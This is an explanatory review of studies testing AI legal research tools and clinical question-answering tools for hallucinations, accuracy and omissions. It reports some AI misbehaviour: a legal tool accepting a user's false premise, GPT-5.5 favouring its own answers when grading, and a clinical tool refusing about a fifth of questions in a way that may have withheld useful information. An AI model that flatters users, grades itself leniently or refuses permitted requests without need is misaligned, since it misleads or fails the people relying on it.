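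The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible response that is completely false. LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked its tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case, with a real citation, in which a different judge wrote the opinion.

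### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released their study as a preprint in May 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of selecting questions the tools had answered badly.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

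The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply. An accurate response was correct and supported by valid authority. An incomplete response failed to answer the question, or answered correctly without citing anything. The researchers graded every response by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the scores, regraded 48 responses and agreed with 85% of the original grades.

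| Tool | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, treatises, practice guides | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations, editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Articles by in-house lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

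The last column leaves out the incomplete responses and divides the hallucinated ones by the rest.

GPT-4, given the same questions but no documents, hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools hallucinated less often, but Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because they gave fewer full answers. Magesh and colleagues found that when the tools did answer, Lexis+ AI was clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4, but the other two were not significantly more trustworthy.

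The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess at questions it might otherwise have declined to answer. They also counted an entire answer as hallucinated if it contained one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to be marked wrong. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219.

### Why the tools went wrong

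Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and work out the likely cause of a hallucination. The percentages below are shares of each tool's hallucinated responses. They add up to more than 100% for some tools because a response can go wrong in more than one way.

| Cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
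| Poor retrieval | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining moral turpitude, an unrelated term | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | Asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about a tax court deadline | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing the defendant's announcement | 28% | 61% | 49% |
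| Agreeing with the user | In a trial run before the study, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool could search every document needed to answer the questions, so gaps in the collection do not explain their errors. They had similar material, but Lexis+ AI more often found the wrong document, while Westlaw's tool more often misread a relevant one. Reasoning errors contributed to about 20 hallucinated responses per 100 questions for Westlaw's tool and about 5 for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, including in one Supreme Court case.

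Ask Practical Law AI had the most carefully vetted collection of the three, produced by more than 650 lawyer-editors. Asked when the "undue burden" test applies in abortion cases, it answered as if the test were still law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The model made this error even though all three articles it cited discussed the change, and one had the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

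A case-law database has to keep judgments that later courts overruled, because lawyers need to trace how the law changed, so editors can only flag them. Lexis+ AI once described a California ruling on car searches as good law and, as support, cited the case that had overturned it.

Westlaw puts red flags on cases that are no longer good law on some point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its tool used the flags to hide citations to those cases while still repeating what they had held. A reader would then see an outdated rule with no source beside it, which would make the error harder to trace even though the flag was correct.

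The tools handled questions with false premises better than their reputation suggests. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user, and accuracy was highest on these questions. The grading was also more lenient there, since a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that no relevant sources were found.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the preprint had no results for Westlaw's main tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that legal research in primary sources was not that tool's "intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Dahn's "nearly zero" claim had referred to the product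 the researchers had not tested.

This was a fair objection, and Thomson Reuters then granted access. The researchers ran their questions through Westlaw's tool on 23–27 May 2024. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, and about twice as many hallucinated ones.

Dahn replied on the Thomson Reuters blog that the results differed dramatically from the company's own tests, which showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford list included types of questions that Westlaw's tool rarely or never receives. He also noted that the product's homepage warned users about inaccuracies.

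Magesh and colleagues accept part of this. They deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday use, which only the vendors could measure. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, and a few dozen clear failures were enough to show that it had not. Dahn's own figure of 90% means one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless hallucination means only invented cases.

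LexisNexis welcomed the first version of the Stanford study. Its press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), said that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product, Ask Practical Law AI, had a much smaller collection. When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool that year, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and again limited the guarantee to linked citations.

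The 17% and 33% rates are for software from the spring of 2024, and today's rates may differ. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw's owner released that August.

### A trial with law students

A lawyer can catch a tool's mistake before anyone else sees it, so *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured the finished work of people using AI. The study was a randomised trial in autumn 2024 with upper-level law students from Minnesota and Michigan. The March 2025 preprint reported on 127 students, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version.

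Each student completed six assignments, including writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, and the researchers randomised which assignments went with which tool. Vincent AI is a RAG product that retrieves from a legal database. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model that worked through problems at length before answering and had no retrieval.

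Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work on four of the six assignments. The gains were 10–28% with o1-preview and 8–15% with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Using o1-preview also deepened the students' legal analysis on three assignments. But the graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and only 3 in the work done with Vincent AI, about as many as in the work done without AI.

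If all 127 students finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, so there were about four hallucinations per 100 assignments with the reasoning model and about one with the RAG tool. The vendor, vLex, claimed in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the human students. The counts were so small that one or two more errors could have reversed that ranking.

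The trial is good evidence that people can use a retrieval tool without adding invented material to their work, but weaker evidence that the closed database in particular is responsible. Vincent AI was not simply o1-preview with a database attached, and it also supplied ready-made prompts, so the two conditions differed in several ways. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model, which vendors had already begun to do.

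OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the trial. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for it.

### Legal products against ChatGPT

By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT searched the web by default, so lawyers were now choosing between a legal database and a model that could search the web. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Six law firms helped write the 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later dropped because it contained an error. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI.

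Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the legal products' average. On sources, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT beat them in only one of the ten categories, questions that needed the latest information.

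LLRX takes the accuracy scores to mean that roughly one response in five contains errors. But graders gave each answer up to three marks for accuracy, so an average of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers earned no marks and the rest earned full marks, or that three fifths lost one mark each and the rest earned full marks. A law firm would find a tool with the first pattern of errors far more dangerous.

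Two of the published examples show what each kind of source contributed. One question was about the 2025–2026 limits on campaign donations. All the legal products answered correctly, while ChatGPT suggested looking at the election commission's website. Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited an article instead of the laws. None of the legal products found all the relevant states, and none accounted for Colorado's recent repeal of its law.

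Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in Vals AI's test. Vals AI had invited the most widely used vendors, but some that had signed up for the legal research part of an earlier study opted out when it became a separate test. Participants could also withdraw before publication. This probably makes the remaining products look better than they are, since vendors with poor results could drop out. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

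The lawyers' score of 69% also needs careful interpretation. They wrote shorter answers and lost marks for omitting points in the answer key, but fewer of their answers scored zero. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker", they recognized that it concerned securities and got full marks. The AI products scored from 3% to 80% on it, and some mistook it for a question about real estate.

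### A 2026 test of state statutes

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in 2026 to an independent retest of the two big vendors, but it covers a narrower task: surveying the law of all fifty states at once. Westlaw advertises that its tool for this saves "hours or even days", and LexisNexis promises to do in minutes what used to take weeks.

The researchers, also at Stanford, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state allows officials to recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. They took the answers from a comparison of state laws that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. Some of the researchers helped develop STARA, the third tool in the test.

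| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often. For example, it answered that Alaska could recover food stamps this way and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis+ AI answered no too often and missed about seven in ten of the provisions that exist. It left Alabama off its list, although an Alabama statute allows this kind of recovery.

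The commercial tools' scores may be somewhat too low. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that in many cases STARA had correctly identified laws that the government's lawyers had overlooked, including self-employment schemes in five states. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, which had far more errors to check, so some of the 596 Westlaw "yes" answers marked false may be right. Westlaw also accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other tools.

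Even on the uncorrected answers, STARA was 19 points more accurate than Lexis+ AI and 25 points more accurate than Westlaw's tool. Like them, it searches statutes, but it also tracks how the sections of a code fit together and adds the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision. A language model then judges whether each provision answers the question. Optional keyword filters reduce the cost by narrowing the search first, but they can exclude relevant provisions. The researchers had set up these filters for unemployment law, an advantage the commercial tools did not have.

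### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how errors from a major publisher's tool ended up in a criminal appeal. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky and was challenging the longer sentence he received for leading others in drug trafficking. The judges first became suspicious because his lawyer's brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they then checked its citations.

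| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the sentencing guidelines | It contains a sentence about "mere presence or knowledge" | The sentence is not there |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a similar increase, with a quotation explaining why | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not there |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court threw out an increase because nobody had shown that the defendant directed anyone | The court did so over a counting rule, the defendant had conceded directing others, and the quotation is not there |

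All three sources are real. The judges searched other relevant authorities for the quotations and found nothing similar, so a simple mix-up between cases was unlikely.

The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that AI had produced the false quotations. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours, and he followed the same process for the reply brief. By his account, CoCounsel attached invented quotations to real authorities. The opinion includes neither the original draft nor any response from Thomson Reuters, so it is less clear how much of the rest came from the tool. The opinion also leaves open whether CoCounsel had retrieved the two judgments before writing about them, which makes the case poor evidence about what retrieval can prevent.

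Howe filed both briefs without properly checking the authorities they cited, and repeated two of the false quotations in the second. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges answered that lawyers must verify every citation, whatever tool they use, and that leaving supervision to staff did not meet that duty. They cited Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted legal publishers can also be wrong.

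The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

Software that compared quotations with the sources would have caught all three false ones, but not the claim that *Washington* reversed the sentence increase.

### Separating the corpus from the model and the user

None of these studies tested the same model with both a closed legal database and the open web, so none isolates the effect of the collection. The closest comparison with open generation is between Westlaw's tool and GPT-4, because the tool appears to have run on GPT-4. The tool's rate of hallucinated responses was ten percentage points lower than GPT-4's, but the tool also gave fewer full answers, and the two had different instructions.

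The best evidence on how legal databases compare with the open web is the Vals AI test, in which the legal products matched ChatGPT on accuracy and beat it on sources. This suggests that a legal database improves the citations more than the answers, at least on questions whose answers are also online. But the legal products may have used weaker models than ChatGPT, which could have hidden some of the database's benefit.

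In the statute test, the tools' accuracy varied by 25 points, even though state codes are public and every tool claimed to cover them. This shows how much accuracy depends on the software around a collection. A publisher would probably reduce errors more by improving how its tool searches and reads the statutes than by vetting them again.

The argument for restricting a tool to a legal database is strongest for invented cases. Afane and colleagues observe that the fabricated citations courts have reported came largely from consumer chatbots and seldom from commercial legal platforms. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers draft with each kind of tool, so these reports can't be used to calculate a fabrication rate for either. Courts also notice a nonexistent case much more easily than a real case that a brief misdescribes.

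A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name in a free database, but all of Howe's citations would have passed that check. Someone had to read *Washington* to find out that it was decided the other way. Magesh and colleagues warn that checking every claim this way undercuts the time savings that vendors promise.

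## What tests of medical question-answering tools found

In the summer of 2026, three research teams published comparisons of AI tools made for doctors with general models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. The general models did better in one study and the medical tools did better in the other two. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the first study, said that medical vendors credit retrieval from "great content" for making their tools better, and that his team wanted to know whether it does (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, STAT News). The three studies provide much more evidence about how well the products perform than about how much their content contributes.

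### What the tools search

OpenEvidence is free for licensed clinicians. The company says about 650,000 American physicians, roughly two thirds of the total, use it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). It licenses articles from leading journals and sells advertising to drug and device makers. As of February 2025, its answers drew on 35 million peer-reviewed publications, according to a profile by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

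UpToDate has 7,600 contributors, according to *Bringing AI to UpToDate* (Southwick, 2025). Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, announced a chat version called Expert AI in September 2025. On its product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, the company promises answers drawn solely from its own content.

Expert AI therefore comes close to using a fully closed, vetted corpus. OpenEvidence's collection is much less strictly vetted. Peer reviewers approved its 35 million articles for publication, but nobody approved them as advice on treating patients, and old trials stay in the literature after newer ones contradict them. In July 2026, OpenEvidence began giving each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results.

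Outsiders do not know which language models OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer's Expert AI run on, what instructions the models receive or how the search works. OpenEvidence's software has no public version number, so a researcher who tests it twice cannot tell what changed between tests. Wolters Kluwer's *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* describes how the company evaluates Expert AI. One of its three questions is whether an answer is faithful to the publisher's clinical content, so an answer that accurately repeated an outdated article would pass on that question.

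### The NYU study: general models ahead

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence and Expert AI against three general models in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. In the paper's 2025 preprint, general models outscored the same two tools. The published version, in *Nature Medicine*, has newer models and, more importantly, a new test.

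For that test, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

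| System | Average score (1–4) | Problems in graders' notes | Of these, safety-critical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 19 | 4 |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 33 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 52 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 20 | 3 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Their reliability score was 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although their marks were usually within a point of each other. The averages are therefore more reliable than the score of any one answer.

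The last two columns are rougher because graders could leave a note with a low score, and the researchers sorted the notes into types of error afterwards, sometimes counting one note under several types. Of the 52 counted for OpenEvidence, 13 were complaints that an answer was disorganised and only 4 were factual errors, compared with 3 each for GPT and Claude. News coverage described all 52 as errors.

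OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. That conclusion fits the low count of factual errors but not the 12 safety-critical omissions. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, still below Claude's 3.52.

Graders also marked any answer they thought contained harmful content or a hallucination. The systems did not differ significantly in the rate of either, but with only 100 questions the study could easily have missed a difference in rare events.

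The general models had web search switched on, so this was a contest between two kinds of retrieval. Nobody scored the citations, where a curated collection might have done better. (An audit of OpenEvidence's references found no fabricated ones.)

### UpToDate's refusals

Expert AI refused to answer 19 of the 100 questions. Google showed no summary for 6, and each of the other systems refused between 1 and 3. Contrary Research writes that OpenEvidence gives no response when the research is inconclusive, but this evidently did not happen often.

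Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, replied that the study had confused clinical quality with "complete-sounding answers". He argued that declining to answer a risky or underspecified question may be safer, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*.

The refusals may account for most of Expert AI's low score. The researchers set refusals aside when they sorted the notes on low-scoring responses, which suggests that graders had given the refusals low scores. If every refusal got a 1, the other 81 answers averaged 3.68, about level with Gemini. If the refusals averaged 2, the answers averaged 3.44, a little below Claude. The notes also recorded about as many problems for Expert AI (20) as for GPT (21) and Claude (19). So when Expert AI answered, it seems to have done about as well as most of the general models, though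 it may have refused the hardest questions.

One way to judge whether the refusals were right would be to read the other five systems' answers to the same 19 questions. Bonis has a strong case if several of those answers were dangerous, but if they were good, the refusals denied doctors useful information without protecting anyone. The reason for each refusal also matters. Bonis describes caution about badly posed questions, but a gap in UpToDate's articles would produce the same blank response.

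### Peer review and the conflict-of-interest charge

The first version of the NYU paper used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring guides. It included no real clinical questions. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 scored highest.

A peer reviewer called one of the two tests circular because OpenAI had made the test, its grader and one of the leading models. The reviewer also objected that both tests were public, so general models might have learned the answers in training. The researchers had used the clinical tools through a web browser but the general models through programming interfaces (APIs), which avoid a website's hidden limits. *Nature Medicine* asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians and a way to address the possibility that models had already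 seen the answers.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded with the 100 NYU questions, which had never been public. They also replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. The reviewer pointed out that the panel was made up of the models being tested, and asked the researchers to treat the physicians' scores as the main evidence, which they agreed to do. They did not match the answers' length or layout, arguing that doctors have to read whatever layout a product gives them. A grader who knew OpenEvidence's style might therefore have recognised its answers.

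General models scored much higher than the medical tools on the public tests. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. OpenEvidence replied that general models had been exposed to the questions and answers. It also gave an example, quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, in which it lost 20% for not using a particular email header. These are reasonable objections to the public tests, but they do not apply to the NYU questions. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the NYU questions, and Wolters Kluwer called the sample non-reproducible. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set.

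OpenEvidence went further and demanded a retraction and an apology. It alleged that the researchers had asked to use its API for a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports the allegation and Oermann's reply that the team stands by the results and disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal require.

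The dispute depends on when the researchers asked for access and what they were building, so the date the journal received the paper, 1 December 2025, does not settle it. Because the graders were blinded, they could not have singled out answers to mark down because of a grudge. A grudge could still have influenced which 100 questions the researchers used, and outsiders would need the full set to check.

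### The Feng study: OpenEvidence ahead

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The researchers posted their results less than two weeks later in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, on 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June. The questions were lightly reworded to protect privacy.

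The graders were 149 practising physicians, and each received questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five qualities. The main measure was

win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons.

It runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. Ties count as neither.

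| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 | +30 | +39 | +31 | +26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | +4 | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | −14 | −14 | −4 | −9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | −19 | −22 | −30 | −18 |

These figures measure how often doctors preferred an answer, not how often it was right. In comparisons with Claude, for example, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate 38% of the time and otherwise called a tie or preferred Claude. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 10 when the researchers counted only answers that a doctor found "much better".

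Doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read both answers and make five judgments. A specialist can notice a mistake in a familiar field in that time, but can't look up many references. The doctors whose ratings are in the table did not see the citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality. An answer can name a guideline in its text, which gives doctors some basis for judging its sources, but their ratings probably also reflected a good general impression of the answer. A smaller group who did see citations preferred OpenEvidence even more strongly on source quality (by 59 points) and verifiability (by 60 points).

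OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.8% responded. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

About half the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more than the others did. Its lead on accuracy was 34 points among account holders, but it was still 23 points among the rest. Answer length doesn't explain the lead either, since OpenEvidence was ahead on all five qualities even when its answer was shorter.

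### NOHARM: errors of omission

Neither of these studies measured in detail what an answer left out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test around such omissions. They substantially revised their results in July 2026. The test uses 100 cases made from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about a patient, plus 1,000 variants with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice.

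For each case, the researchers listed possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency room. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or higher belong in the plan, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Software then compares each system's written advice with the list.

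In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions, an error of commission. Errors of omission are less conspicuous, such as failing to order a urine test for a simple urinary infection or to tell the patient when to come back.

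The July version tested 20 general and medical models and four clinical retrieval tools, made by OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the other models in 8.9% to 24.6%. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

Advice that leaves out an urgent test can still consist entirely of true statements, each correctly cited to an approved guideline. Checking the sources or citations would not reveal the omission.

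Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. The comparison overstates the harm of a chatbot refusing to answer, because a doctor who gets no answer will normally still treat the patient.

The grading software was strict, often counting an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up that a doctor might provide anyway. The error rates therefore describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. They are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many patients would be harmed.

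The clinical tools' lead was less clear in an earlier round. Amboss's tool scored 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and Glass Health's tool 59.0%, according to Advisory Board (2026). The researchers had no API access to the best-known clinical products at the time. To persuade the companies to grant it, they published their code, scoring guide and sample cases in June.

This created a risk that vendors would prepare for the test. To check for this, the researchers trained or prompted two models with the published cases. Both models did almost perfectly on those cases and much worse on the unpublished ones, and no product showed the same pattern. The check would detect memorised answers, but not a vendor that had told its model to list more actions, which would raise the score on both sets.

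Stanford programmes, the US National Institutes of Health and other public and charitable funders supported the researchers. Several of the researchers consult for Google or Google DeepMind, which would, if anything, favour the general models. The study did not include Expert AI from Wolters Kluwer, which told Palmer that it evaluates requests for API access carefully because research methods vary. The companies that took part quickly used the results. Doximity boasted of outranking OpenEvidence, though the difference was not significant, and OpenEvidence announced that physicians had chosen it over every other chatbot combined.

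The physicians were 101 generalists who wrote plans for some of the same cases. They did better with AI than without it, but they often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have been better than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's.

### Why the results differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
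|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU's private GPT | OpenEvidence | Stanford doctors' messages to specialists |
| Who graded | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Software, using physicians' ratings |
| What they scored | Each answer alone | Two answers side by side | Actions recommended or left out |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API | API |
| Main tests run | February 2026 | June 2026 | May–June 2026 |
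| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The obvious explanation is the origin of the questions. Doctors probably send different questions to a general chatbot and a medical reference tool, so each study may have favoured the kind of product its questions came from. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short, while those in the Feng study were far longer. (The 20 examples that Feng and colleagues printed are all a single sentence or less, so length may not be the main difference.)

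But the origin of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench, though in different samples. On these questions, OpenEvidence trailed the general models by at least 14 percentage points in the NYU study, but led on all five qualities in the Feng study, with a win difference of 14 points on accuracy.

On HealthBench, then, the scoring is a likelier cause. The NYU team had three general models mark answers against OpenAI's guides, which give points for specific features, while the Feng team asked specialists which answer they preferred. The use of AI judges may matter less than the guides. Feng and colleagues also gave three general models the pairs of answers to their OpenEvidence questions that the doctors had seen. The models generally agreed on which system was best, though GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers.

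Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of OpenEvidence in the February study and behind it in the June study, so newer general models do not explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved in those four months, but nobody outside the company can tell without version numbers.

The way researchers accessed the tools may have affected the results. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through an API, and the products did worse by hand every time. The two sets of tests took place on different dates, so product updates may explain part of the difference. Still, the NYU team tested the clinical tools by hand and the general models through APIs, which may have put the clinical tools at a disadvantage.

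Refusals affect the studies differently. The Feng study did not include Expert AI, the tool that refuses most. In NOHARM, a refusal would count as leaving out every recommended action. If Expert AI refused 19% of NOHARM's cases, and the refused cases were typical, the refusals alone would produce severe errors in about 7% of all cases (0.19 × 0.37). Expert AI would then rank below the other four clinical tools even if all its answers were perfect.

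The results differ most on omissions. The NYU graders noted more safety-critical omissions from OpenEvidence than from any other system, while NOHARM found fewer severe errors in the clinical tools than in the general models, and most of those errors were omissions. NOHARM is the better evidence on omissions because specialists decided what each answer needed to contain before anyone scored it, whereas the NYU counts come from optional notes. However, NOHARM does not test short factual questions, for which a long list of actions may be more than a doctor wants.

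### Triage and earlier evaluations

Triage means judging how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 ways. The product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined whether OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, fails in the same way, and found that it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies.

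That is a large improvement, but one emergency in eight is still a lot. The two products also have different users. A doctor who reads that a patient can wait has usually seen the patient and can overrule the advice, while a consumer may stay at home. Triage depends heavily on how cautious a product's makers tell it to be, so a better collection of articles may not explain the difference.

There was little evidence of any kind before 2026. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* searched four databases and found only eleven studies by January 2026, with widely varying methods. By then, the company behind OpenEvidence reported that about 400,000 American physicians used the tool every day.

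None of this research measured whether patients got better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### Why the effect of the sources remains unknown

Like the tests of legal tools, each study compared whole products. OpenEvidence combines an unknown model, a large collection of journal articles, hidden instructions and a layout for doctors. The general models in the NYU and Feng studies could search the open web and had few instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the results. The sources may have differed less than the marketing suggests, because a web search can also find guidelines and the abstracts of journal articles.

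NOHARM provides some evidence that the hidden instructions affect performance. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. Wu and colleagues think this is because the clinical tools already had carefully written instructions. The clinical tools outperformed the general models with every prompt, so instructions don't fully explain their advantage, but some of the apparent benefit of medical sources may come from telling a model what doctors need.

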